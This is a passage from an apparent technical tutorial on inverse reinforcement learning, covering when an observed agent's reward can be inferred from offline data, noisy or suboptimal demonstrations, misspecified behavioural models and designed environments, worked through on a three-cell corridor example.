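Exploration may be dangerous or impossible, for example if the agent is a helicopter pilot. The observer then has only the agent's trajectories and perhaps a record of someone else acting in the same environment. Some actions may appear in neither.

Lazzati and colleagues show that even an unlimited amount of such data may not determine the gap. In their example, an episode has two steps. The first action in the starting state always leads to a state with no reward. Neither the agent nor anyone else ever takes the second action, so the data don't show whether it leads to the same state or to one with a reward of 1. The gap is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and more observations of the first action can't settle which is true.

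The check calculates the smallest and largest gap over all environments that agree with the data. If the largest gap is within the threshold, the reward passes whatever the untried actions do. If the smallest gap exceeds the threshold, the reward fails. Otherwise, there isn't enough data to tell whether the reward passes.

Suppose an observer of the corridor has seen only the agent's walks from cell 1 and doesn't know where the untried actions lead. For the reward $(0, 0, 1)$, the agent's return is 8.1. If every untried action has the same effect as the agent's own action, the gap is 0. If some untried action in cell 1 leads straight to cell 3, the best possible return is 9 and the gap is 0.9. For $(0.95, 0, 1)$, the agent's return is 9.05 and the best possible is 9.95, so the gap again lies between 0 and 0.9. The true gaps are 0 and 0.45, but the observer can't tell these rewards apart without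 knowing what the stay action does in cell 1.

Requiring the largest gap to be zero is very strict. If the only data come from a deterministic agent, the gap can be zero only for rewards under which the agent's action has the highest immediate reward in every state it visits. Any action with a higher immediate reward might lead to a state just as good as the one the agent went to, and would then be better overall. The requirement therefore excludes every reward under which the agent gives up immediate reward for more reward later. Lazzati and colleagues call this a "bitter lesson" and note that a threshold above zero allows some of these rewards.

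A second record that includes more actions narrows the range. The data required grows with the inverse of the frequency of the rarest state-action pair in that record, so learning about an action that appears once in ten thousand episodes takes a lot of data. The offline method, CATY-OFF-IRL, is also still limited to small environments.

### Testing optimality from noisy choices

The record of the agent's choices may contain errors. Suppose a camera records the corridor agent's moves in cell 2 and gets 5% of them wrong. If the agent's reward is $(0, 0, 1)$, it should always go right from that cell. An exact check would reject this reward as soon as the camera recorded any other move, even if the agent had always gone right.

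A statistical test calculates how often an optimal agent would produce a record with at least as many wrong moves as the one observed. In 200 visits by an optimal agent, the camera would record about 10 wrong moves by mistake. It would record 14 or more about 13% of the time, so 14 wrong moves are weak evidence against optimality. It would record 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time, so 20 are strong evidence.

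If the observer rejects the reward after recording 16 or more wrong moves, the probability of rejecting it when the agent is optimal is about 4%. The probability of failing to reject it when the agent is not optimal depends on how the agent behaves. If the agent makes a wrong move on 5% of its visits, the observer would record about 19 wrong moves on average and would fail to reject the reward about one time in five. More visits would reduce both error rates.

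To test whether the agent is optimal for *any* reward in some class, the observer can find the reward that explains the data with the fewest recording errors, then judge whether the camera would plausibly make that many. This test is informative only if the class is restricted. If rewards may depend on the action, then for every deterministic policy there is some reward that makes it the only optimal one, so the test would almost never detect an agent that isn't pursuing anything.

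Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time Problems*, developed a test for agents that gather evidence and decide when to stop. They used revealed preference theory from economics to derive conditions under which the agent's choices are consistent with minimising some cost. For finite datasets, they added a statistical test and bounded its error probabilities.

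## What if the agent is not exactly optimal?

Suppose the corridor agent has the reward $(0, 0, 1)$ but hesitates once. It steps from cell 1 to cell 2, stays there for one step, then moves on to cell 3 and stays. In cell 2, staying has a Q-value of 8.1 and going right has 9, so the exact check rejects the agent's true reward. Because the agent both stays in cell 2 and leaves it, exact optimality requires the two actions to be equally good, which means $R_2 = R_3$. Apart from constants, the only state-only reward that passes is $(0, 1, 1)$, when scaled to run from 0 to 1. The check therefore accepts a wrong reward, one that gives the agent no reason to go on to cell 3.

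The hesitation lowered the agent's return by 0.81, from 8.1 to 7.29. The exact check does not account for the size of the loss, and more data makes the problem worse, because if the agent occasionally tries every action in every cell, only constant rewards eventually pass. To avoid this, the observer has to assume something about the agent's errors, either how much they reduce its return or how their frequency depends on that reduction.

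### A bound on the agent's loss

The simplest repair is to reuse the threshold from the last section and accept a reward if the agent's suboptimality gap under it is at most some number $\epsilon$, which now describes the agent's errors and not the observer's. The certificate from linear programming needs only one change. Some $v$ must satisfy the Bellman inequalities and

$$\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,v(s) \;-\; \text{the agent's expected return under } r \;\leq\; \epsilon.$$

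For a fixed $\epsilon$, these constraints are still linear in $r$ and $v$. The accepted rewards no longer form a cone, because scaling the reward also scales the gap. The observer again has to fix the scale of the reward first.

For the hesitating agent, which starts in cell 1, $\epsilon = 0.81$ works well. Among rewards that run from 0 to 1, the check accepts $(0, b, 1)$ for any $b$ and $(a, 0, 1)$ for $a$ up to 0.9, just as it would for an agent that never hesitated. The only other rewards it accepts are $(0, 1, c)$ with $c$ of at least 0.89, which make cell 2 slightly better than cell 3. With $\epsilon = 2$, the check accepts even $(1, 0, 0.97)$, under which the agent should never have left cell 1.

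### What other agents' mistakes reveal

Imperfect agents can also add information. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, consider an observer who watches one optimal agent and several worse ones, all with the same reward. Their example is a racing team that has data from professionals, test drivers and beginners. For each worse agent $i$, the observer knows a bound $\xi_i$ on how far the agent's value falls below the optimal agent's in any state.

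Suppose the optimal agent in the corridor walks right and stays in cell 3, which shows that cell 3 is at least as good as cell 2. A second agent stops in cell 2 instead, and the observer knows that it loses at most 0.9 by doing so, whichever cell it starts from. Starting from cell 2, it loses $9(R_3 - R_2)$, so $R_3 - R_2$ is at most 0.1. Of all the rewards from 0 to 1 that fit the optimal agent, only $(0, b, 1)$ with $b$ of at least 0.9 remain.

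Poiani and colleagues express this through the penalties $\zeta(s,a)$ in Metelli and colleagues' formula, which give the return lost by taking action $a$ once. An agent's total loss is the cost of each mistake times how often the agent makes it, so each extra agent adds the linear constraints

$$\sum_s d_i(s) \sum_a \pi_i(a\mid s)\,\zeta(s,a) \;\leq\; \xi_i,$$

one for each starting state, where $d_i(s)$ is the agent's expected discounted number of visits to $s$. An agent that copies the optimal one adds nothing, since all its penalties are zero. With rewards between 0 and 1, neither does an agent with a bound of $1/(1-\gamma)$ or more, because no policy can lose more than that. The most informative agents behave very differently from the optimal one and do almost as well.

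The smaller set takes more data to estimate. Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating it is never easier than with a single agent, and that if the worse agents randomise, the number of samples needed can also grow as their actions become rarer.

An upper limit on the loss can never exclude a constant reward, because every policy has zero loss under such a reward. Lazzati and colleagues define a feasible set for an agent whose loss lies between a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$. A positive $L$ excludes constant rewards, but it may also make the set non-convex, in which case a single linear program cannot describe it. Kim and colleagues keep the constraints linear by comparing agents. If the observer knows that one agent outperforms another by some margin, the difference between their returns must be at least that margin.

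### Doing without an optimal agent

Kim and colleagues observe no optimal agent, only $K$ imperfect ones, each with a declared bound $\epsilon^k$, and keep the rewards under which every agent meets its bound. The same function $v$ works for all the agents because the best achievable return depends on the reward, not on who is acting. To fix the scale, they require the rewards for all state-action pairs to be nonnegative and sum to 1 and, as before, multiply returns by $1-\gamma$.

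Adding an agent can only shrink the set or leave it as it was. It shrinks exactly when, under some reward accepted so far, the new agent would lose more than its declared bound. Checking this directly means searching over rewards and policies together, so Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary. Let $Z$ be the number of state-action pairs that earlier agents visited, and $\alpha$ the share of its discounted time that the new agent spends on other pairs. The set shrinks if

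$$\epsilon' \;<\; \frac{\alpha}{Z}.$$

The proof uses the reward that gives $1/Z$ for each pair already visited and nothing for the rest. This is a familiar degenerate reward, which only rewards agents for doing what they did. All the earlier agents are optimal under it, while the new one loses $\alpha/Z$, so a declared bound below $\alpha/Z$ excludes this reward. If the first corridor agent walks from cell 1 to cell 3 and stays there, it uses three pairs. A second agent that stops in cell 2 spends 90% of its discounted time on a new pair (staying in cell 2), so any bound below $0.9/3 = 0.3$ shrinks the set.

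Kim and colleagues then ask how close the accepted set is to the feasible set of the optimal policy, a policy that nobody has demonstrated. They measure the mismatch by the largest loss the optimal policy would have under any accepted reward. Even if the mismatch is zero, the usual ambiguity remains, because the observer knows only what they would have learned from watching an optimal agent.

Their first guarantee depends on how close the demonstrations are to optimal. The mismatch is at most the distance between the optimal occupancy measure and an agent's, plus the bound on that agent's loss. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all state-action pairs, and the observer may average several agents' occupancy measures before computing it. For the agent that hesitates once in cell 2, the distance is 0.18. If the true reward is $(0, 0, 1)$, rescaled to sum to 1 over the nine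 pairs, the agent's loss is 0.027. With that as the bound, the mismatch is at most about 0.21.

The second guarantee can hold even if every agent is far from optimal. Take any reward $\tilde r$ under which the optimal policy would lose more than $\delta$, and any reward $r'$ that does make it optimal. The loss of agent $k$ under $\tilde r$ is the sum of three terms:

- the optimal policy's loss under $\tilde r$, which is more than $\delta$
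- the change in the optimal policy's lead over agent $k$ when $\tilde r$ replaces $r'$
- agent $k$'s loss under $r'$.

If the lead doesn't shrink and agent $k$'s loss under $r'$ is within $\delta$ of its declared bound, the sum exceeds the bound and the check rejects $\tilde r$. If the observer can find such an $r'$ and such an agent for every bad reward, the mismatch is at most $\delta$. The agents must therefore cover enough different situations, and their bounds must be nearly tight. If the observer declares loose bounds to be safe, this guarantee no longer holds.

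### Experiments with imperfect agents

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. The optimal policy takes the best action at every portal. In one version, the first demonstrator knew how to act at one portal, the second at two, and so on up to all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew how to act at a different single portal. For comparison, they fitted a *maximum-entropy* model, which finds the one reward that makes the pooled behaviour most probable under an assumed pattern of noise. The table shows the optimal policy's average loss under the inferred reward over 20 random maps.

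| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Intersecting sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Intersecting sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is more striking because none of its demonstrators ever became good. A low loss doesn't prove that the inferred reward is informative, since a constant reward would have zero loss. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by choosing, from the accepted set, the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. They declared the same bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, however many portals it knew, so the experiment doesn't test the method with carefully measured bounds.

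A similar test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Each task was an arithmetic question that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote a placeholder for the others. After training on one demonstrator, the model scored a correct answer higher than one with a single wrong tool name 64% of the time. Training on all five raised this to 75%. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

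Pooling fails because it treats frequent behaviour as good behaviour. Suppose one agent takes the first of two actions 99% of the time and has a bound of 0.01 on its loss, while many others always take the second and have a bound of 1. On Kim and colleagues' scale no loss can exceed 1, so the second group's bounds exclude nothing. The first agent's bound limits any advantage of the second action to about 0.01. A maximum-entropy model with fixed noise levels instead counts each agent's choices as evidence of which action is better, and Kim and colleagues prove that if enough agents take the second action, the model makes it look clearly better.

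### If a declared bound is wrong

These guarantees assume that the declared bounds don't exclude any of the rewards the observer is trying to recover. Kim and colleagues offer no theorem for the case where a bound is wrong, but it follows from the constraints that a bound that is too small can remove the true reward from the set, while one that is too large keeps the true reward and leaves extra ones in.

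In the corridor, suppose the true reward is $(0, 0, 1)$. The agent that stops in cell 2 then loses 9 from that cell. An observer who assumes a loss of at most 0.9 rejects the true reward and concludes that cell 2 is nearly as good as cell 3. The calculation does not reveal the error, because $(0, 0.95, 1)$ and many other rewards satisfy all the constraints. Even contradictory bounds may go unnoticed, because constant rewards always satisfy the constraints. The observer has a chance of detecting a contradiction only after excluding constant rewards.

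When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This suits an engineer who can measure whether the resulting behaviour is good, but it helps less when the aim is to find out what an agent wants, because the observer has no independent measure of success. Declaring a bound is also somewhat circular, because the bound limits a loss measured in the reward the observer is trying to infer. A racing team can use lap times only because it already knows that drivers care about speed.

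### Learning from how often the agent errs

The other approach models how the agent's errors depend on how much reward they lose. Cao and colleagues study an *entropy-regularised* agent, which maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. The bonus at each step is $\lambda$ times the entropy of the agent's choice of action, $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the agent becomes exactly optimal.

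We can derive the rewards that explain such an agent in a few lines. Write $f(s,a)$ for the reward and $V(s)$ for the agent's value, including future bonuses. In state $s$ the agent chooses its probabilities to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\big[Q(s,a) - \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

At the maximum the bracket is the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. The maximised sum is $V(s)$, and it is an average of equal brackets, so each bracket equals $V(s)$. Therefore $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Substituting $Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ gives

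$$f(s,a) \;=\; \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Cao and colleagues prove that the observer may replace $V$ by *any* function $v$ of the state and still get a reward that explains the policy. To see why, define $f$ by the formula with $v$ in place of $V$. Then $f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ equals $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s)$. The agent's Bellman equation is

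$$V(s) = \lambda\log\sum_a \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\big(f(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)\Big),$$

and if we put $v$ into the right-hand side, it becomes $v(s) + \lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)$. The probabilities sum to 1, so this is just $v(s)$. The equation has only one solution, so $v$ is the agent's value function and $\pi$ is its policy.

The formula resembles Metelli and colleagues' formula for an optimal agent, with the penalty $\zeta(s,a)$ replaced by $-\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The observer can now calculate every penalty from how often the agent takes each action, whereas the formula for an optimal agent leaves the penalties for unused actions arbitrary. An action that the agent takes half the time has a penalty of $0.69\lambda$, and one it takes 1% of the time has a penalty of $4.6\lambda$.

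In the corridor, a reward that depends on the action consists of nine numbers. The policy has three probabilities in each cell, which must sum to 1, so the observer learns two independent numbers per cell, or six in all. Three numbers remain free, the values of $v$ in the three cells. For an exactly optimal agent, the feasible set had all nine dimensions.

Some comparisons don't involve $v$ at all. In cell 1, going left and staying both leave the agent where it is. If it stays twice as often as it walks into the wall, the reward for staying is higher by $\lambda\log 2$, or $0.69\lambda$. Comparing staying with going right is harder, because the two actions lead to different cells. If the agent goes right twice as often as it stays, then

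$$f(1,\text{right}) - f(1,\text{stay}) \;=\; 0.69\lambda - 0.9\,\big(v(2)-v(1)\big).$$

The frequencies determine the total advantage of going right, but not how much of it comes immediately and how much later. The agent may enjoy the step itself, or it may dislike the step and take it for what follows. This remaining ambiguity is potential shaping, and more data from this one environment can't remove it.

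### State-only rewards can now fail the check

If the reward depends only on the state, the frequencies are much more informative. Suppose the observer finds the following:

| Cell | left | stay | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

In every cell, an action that leads one cell further right than another is twice as likely as the other. Both actions earn the same immediate reward, so $0.9$ times the increase in $v$ from one cell to the next must be $0.69\lambda$, and $v$ rises by $0.77\lambda$ per cell. The formula gives $R(s) = \lambda\log\pi(\text{stay}\mid s) + 0.1\,v(s)$. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward is about $(0, 0.34, 1)$, and no other reward on that scale fits. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which behaviour identifies a reward that doesn't depend on the action.

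This check can also fail even when degenerate rewards are allowed. The agent's behaviour supplies six numbers, but a state-only reward has only two that matter once we ignore a constant, so the six must satisfy four conditions. For example, the agent in cell 1 must go left exactly as often as it stays. Constant rewards no longer pass automatically, because an agent with a constant reward would take all its actions equally often.

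This precision depends on the noise model. If the observer doesn't know $\lambda$, they can infer the reward only in units of $\lambda$, so its scale remains unknown. The logarithm also makes the inferred reward sensitive to the probabilities of rare actions. Lowering an action's probability from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand raises its inferred penalty by $2.3\lambda$, and an action missing from a short record appears to have an infinite penalty.

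The agent's less common actions also may not be mistakes. Economists who study *dynamic discrete choice*, meaning repeated choices among a few options, assume that each option carries a random bonus that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. The agent always takes the best option, bonus included. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that if the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution of matching scale, this agent has exactly the same policy as the entropy-regularised one, so an observer can't tell the two apart from any record of states and actions. When the agent steps left from cell 2, it may be erring, valuing variety, or responding to something the observer can't see.

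### When the behavioural model is wrong

Real agents won't match any of these models exactly. Skalse and Abate define when an observer can get away with the wrong one. Let $b$ be the assumed behavioural model, which turns a reward into a policy, and $b^*$ the true one. The observer also decides which rewards count as equivalent for the purpose at hand, for example those with the same optimal policies. The assumed model is robust if four conditions hold:

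- If $b(R_1) = b^*(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent.
- Any policy that $b^*$ can produce, $b$ can produce too.
- If $b(R_1) = b(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent.
- The two models are different.

The first condition matters most. If an observer explains a policy with $b$ and infers $R_1$ when the agent's reward is really $R_2$, this condition ensures that the mistake does no harm. The second ensures that the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under the assumed model. The third requires the assumed model to be informative enough even when it is correct, and the last requires only that there is an error to be robust to. In a graded version, Skalse and Abate require the distance between the rewards to be at most $\epsilon$, instead of requiring the rewards to be equivalent.

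Suppose the observer uses the entropy-regularised formula with a $\lambda$ twice the true one. Every penalty doubles, so the inferred reward is twice a reward that explains the behaviour. Both rewards rank all policies in the same order, so the error does no harm. By contrast, an observer who assumes exact optimality infers $(0, 1, 1)$ from the agent that hesitated, although the agent's true reward was $(0, 0, 1)$. These two rewards have different optimal policies.

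Skalse and Abate's finding that even mild errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can ruin the inference may seem surprising, but the formula shows how it happens. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. The inferred reward is then

$$\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - 0.89\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] \;=\; \Big[\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - 0.9\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]\Big] + 0.01\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

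The bracket is a reward that correctly explains the behaviour, and the last term is the error. Since $v$ is arbitrary, the error can be as large as we like. For example, if $\lambda = 1$ and $v$ is 1,000 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere, the reward explains the behaviour in the table perfectly at a discount factor of 0.89. At the true discount factor, it contains an extra 10 for every step that ends in cell 1, so an agent that maximised it would go there and stay. A small mistake about where actions lead has the same effect, because the shaping terms no longer cancel.

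The damage comes from the freedom to choose $v$, so restricting the rewards can limit the damage, but only if the true reward satisfies the restriction. For example, if the corridor's reward depends only on the state, assuming 0.89 instead of 0.9 changes the middle entry of the inferred reward only from 0.337 to 0.342.

The obvious response is to model the agent's behaviour more realistically. Skalse and Abate cite work on agents that discount hyperbolically, as people seem to, and on agents that are sensitive to risk. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate model reduced them. But Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to remove every error from a model of human behaviour, so they ask how much error reward inference can tolerate.

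### Can the observer infer the irrationality as well?

If no fixed model is right, perhaps the observer could learn the agent's reward and its way of making mistakes together. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour can't settle both, even if the observer prefers simple explanations. Three accounts of the corridor agent illustrate the difficulty:

- The agent is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for each action it takes.
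- The agent always chooses the worst action available, and its reward is −1 for each action it takes.
- The agent follows a fixed habit, and its reward could be anything.

All three reproduce the behaviour exactly. The first two assign opposite rewards, so an observer who picks the wrong one and tries to help the agent would do the reverse of what it wants.

Simplicity doesn't help us choose between the three accounts, because each consists of a description of the behaviour plus a line or two. No account that reproduces the behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest description of it, so all three are close to the minimum length. A true account of a person would have to describe both their goals and their biases, and we have no reason to expect it to be shorter.

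One reply is that the true account may be as short as the others, since the most compact way to describe behaviour that results from goals and biases may be to write those down and compute the rest. But to pick out the true account by its length, the observer needs it to be shorter than the others. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the agent minimise it instead of maximising it predicts the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the length.

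Another reply is to observe the agent in more varied situations. A list of habits grows with every new situation, while a goal such as reaching cell 3 can explain behaviour in many of them. This makes the habit explanation less attractive, but it doesn't help distinguish an agent that maximises a reward from one that minimises the negative of that reward, because the two behave identically in every environment.

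The observer could also study the agent's mistakes in tasks where the reward is known, then assume that it makes the same kinds of mistakes elsewhere. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges.

The remaining option is to assume that the agent is roughly rational. Both repairs described above do this, one by limiting how much reward the agent can lose and the other by making large losses rare. The assumption rules out an agent that always chooses the worst action, and it is reasonable for most people in most situations. But Armstrong and Mindermann's point still holds, because the assumption has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

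### Agents that are still learning

So far we have assumed that the agent's way of choosing stays fixed. But someone who is new to a film service may not yet know which films they like, so their early choices are poor evidence of their tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that receives rewards as it acts and improves over time. The observer sees only the agent's actions and has to update its estimate at every step.

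They first assume only that the agent has *no regret*, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$. Regret is the total reward that the best policy would have collected over those steps minus what the agent collected. The assumption works like a declared bound on the average loss per step that tightens with time. If the regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$, for example, the average loss is at most 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

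An observer who wants to know only the best action can again do nearly as well as the agent by predicting a reward for repeating the agent's behaviour. In each state, the observer predicts a reward of 1 for the action the agent last took there and 0 for the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that acting on these predictions loses at most the agent's regret plus the number of states.

If we assume only that the agent has low regret, no method can reliably estimate how the other actions compare with the best one. An agent that always takes the first action has no regret whether only that action is rewarded or all actions are rewarded equally. The observer can't distinguish these cases, so in at least one of them the average error in the estimated reward never shrinks to zero.

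The result changes if the agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that the probability of each action is proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{its estimated value})$, and if its estimates converge to the truth. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. When there is only one state, the observer takes the share $p_t(a)$ of past choices in which the agent took action $a$ and computes

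$$R_t(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p_t(a) - \text{the average of } \log p_t \text{ over all actions}\Big).$$

This estimate contains two errors, one because past choices are a random sample and one because the agent made some of them while it was still learning. If the agent's total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the average error per step goes to zero. The bound gets worse when some action is very rare, for the same reason that rare actions were a problem earlier. With several states, the same method recovers the differences between Q-values in each state, but these differences still combine immediate and future rewards.

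An agent that occasionally keeps choosing worse options, and chooses the better of these more often, reveals more about its reward than one that soon settles on the best option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that perfect Boltzmann rationality is implausible for people, since it requires accurate values for every action, including the bad ones. They also leave open how much more an observer could learn by influencing the agent's choices rather than only watching them.

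## What is learned from environments the observer can design freely?

Amin and Singh study an observer who can change the agent's environment as well as watch its behaviour, for example by rebuilding a mouse's maze or sending a driver over different terrain. The observer picks an environment, sees the agent's optimal policy in it, then picks another. The states and the agent's reward stay the same throughout. Since the true reward must fit the behaviour in every environment, the observer keeps only the rewards that satisfy the inequalities from all of them.

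Suppose the corridor agent's reward is $(0.3, 0, 1)$. In the open corridor it walks to cell 3 and stays, which as before fits both $(0, b, 1)$ and $(a, 0, 1)$ with $a$ up to 0.9. The observer then builds a wall between cells 2 and 3. From cell 2 the agent turns back to cell 1, and in cell 1 it stays, so the observer learns that $R_1 \geq R_2$, but not the size of the difference. Apart from constants, only the rewards $(a, 0, 1)$ with $a$ from 0 to 0.9 still fit.

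How much the observer learns depends on the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments, where the feasible set of the first lies strictly inside that of the second. An observer who has used the first learns nothing more from the second, but one who has used only the second may infer a reward that fails in the first.

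### What no environment could reveal

Amin and Singh call two state-only rewards *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever its actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. *Representational ambiguity* is the uncertainty between equivalent rewards, which no experiment can tell apart. *Experimental ambiguity* is the uncertainty between non-equivalent rewards that the environments tried so far don't separate. For the corridor agent, the ambiguity between $(0.3, 0, 1)$ and $(1.6, 1, 3)$ is representational, because the second is twice the first plus 1, while the ambiguity between $(0.3, 0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0, 1)$ is experimental.

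Amin and Singh prove that two non-constant rewards, $R$ and $R'$, are equivalent only if they differ by a positive scale factor and a constant. This is because, if they still differ after both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, there are three possible cases, and in each the observer can build an environment that separates them.

- Some state $x$ is among the worst under $R$ but not under $R'$. Let $y$ be a worst state under $R'$, and give the agent two actions that work from anywhere, one leading to $x$ and the other to $y$. Always going to $y$ is optimal under $R$, since no state is worse than $x$, but not under $R'$.
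- The two rewards have different best states. The same construction works with best in place of worst.
- The best and worst states agree, but some other state $s$ has $R(s) < p < R'(s)$ for some number $p$. One action leads to $s$. The other leads to a best state with probability $p$ and to a worst state otherwise, so its average reward is $p$. An agent with $R$ always takes the gamble and an agent with $R'$ never does.

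Constant rewards fit any behaviour, so no experiment can rule them out. An agent with a constant reward may act exactly like one with preferences, so a method that always recognised constant rewards would sometimes attribute one to an agent that has preferences. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right reward, up to scale and an added constant, only when the agent's reward is not constant. This means the observer has to assume from the start that the agent has preferences.

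### Contests and lotteries

If the observer can set any transition probabilities, Amin and Singh's algorithm can make experimental ambiguity as small as desired, though not zero. It has two stages and needs only two actions.

The first stage finds a best and a worst state. The observer divides the states into pairs. In each state $s$, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the paired state $s'$. If the agent stays, then $R(s) \geq R(s')$, and if it moves, then $R(s') \geq R(s)$. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. A second series of paired comparisons finds a worst state.

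In the second stage, the observer makes the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state $s$, one action stays put and the other is a lottery that leads to the best state with probability $p$ and to the worst with probability $1-p$. The agent compares staying forever with taking the lottery now:

$$\frac{R(s)}{1-\gamma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big[\,p\,R_{\max} + (1-p)\,R_{\min}\big].$$

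On a scale where the worst state has reward 0 and the best has 1, the lottery is better exactly when $p > R(s)$. The observer doesn't need to know the discount factor because it doesn't affect this comparison, although it could determine the result of the check in the original corridor. Each choice the agent makes halves the range of possible values for $R(s)$, and the observer sets the next $p$ to the midpoint of the remaining range. Each state has its own lottery, so one environment halves the range for every state.

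For the corridor agent with reward $(0.3, 0, 1)$, two contests are enough for the first stage. Cell 1 beats cell 2 and then loses to cell 3, so cell 3 is best and cell 2 is worst. The lotteries in cell 1 then go as follows:

| Environment | Chance of cell 3 | Agent in cell 1 | Range left for $R_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | takes the lottery | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 3/8 | takes the lottery | 0.25 to 0.375 |
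| 4 | 5/16 | takes the lottery | 0.25 to 0.3125 |

After seven lotteries the range is 0.297 to 0.305.

### How many environments it takes

For $d$ states and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the algorithm needs about $2\log_2 d + \log_2(1/\epsilon)$ environments, which Amin and Singh write as $O(\log(d/\epsilon))$. With 1,024 states and an error of 0.01, it needs 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 for the lotteries, or 27 in all. The observer can reduce this to 17, because a worst state is always among the losers of the first round, and the observer can compare the losers with one another in the same environments as the winners.

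The second stage has little room for improvement. With two actions, an exactly optimal agent gives one yes-or-no answer per state in each environment, and locating a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 takes about six such answers.

Although there are only 27 environments, they involve about 9,200 separate choices, and the observer has to see all of them. If the observer sees only trajectories, someone has to place the agent in each state in turn, because an agent that stays put or enters a state it can't leave visits very few others.

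The search can also give a wrong result if the agent makes a single mistake. Suppose the agent with $R_1 = 0.3$ mistakenly refuses the first lottery. The observer concludes that $R_1$ is at least 0.5. The agent then correctly takes every later lottery, and the observer ends with a range of 0.5 to 0.508. None of these choices contradict one another. To catch the mistake, the observer could offer a lottery whose chance of cell 3 is outside the final range, say 45%. The agent would take it, and only constant rewards would then fit all of its choices.

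### The link to von Neumann and Morgenstern

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described the same way of measuring utility in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in the 1940s. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. For any outcome in between, a person compares having it for certain with a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is the value of *p* at which the person is indifferent between the two. Their scale, too, is fixed only up to a choice of unit and zero point.

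Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the existence of a utility scale from axioms about a person's preferences, such as that someone who prefers one outcome to another should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third outcome. Amin and Singh assume that the agent maximises expected reward. If it doesn't, the lotteries measure something other than reward. The economist Maurice Allais argued in 1953 that people give extra weight to certainty. If an agent did this when choosing between a lottery and staying in its current state, an observer would mistake the extra weight for a higher reward in that state.

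### Two environments are enough for a noisy agent

The observer needs far fewer environments for the entropy-regularised agent of the last section, whose action frequencies also show how strongly it prefers one action to another. In one environment, its reward must have the form $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$, where $v$ could be any function of the state. A second environment gives a second expression for the same reward. Mark everything from the second environment with a tilde. Setting the two expressions equal gives

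$$\big(v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]\big) - \big(\tilde v(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde v(s')]\big) \;=\; \lambda\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s) - \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

for every state and action. The observer knows the right-hand side from the two sets of frequencies, and the left-hand side is linear in the unknown values $v$ and $\tilde v$. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|S||A|$ equations in $2|S|$ unknowns.

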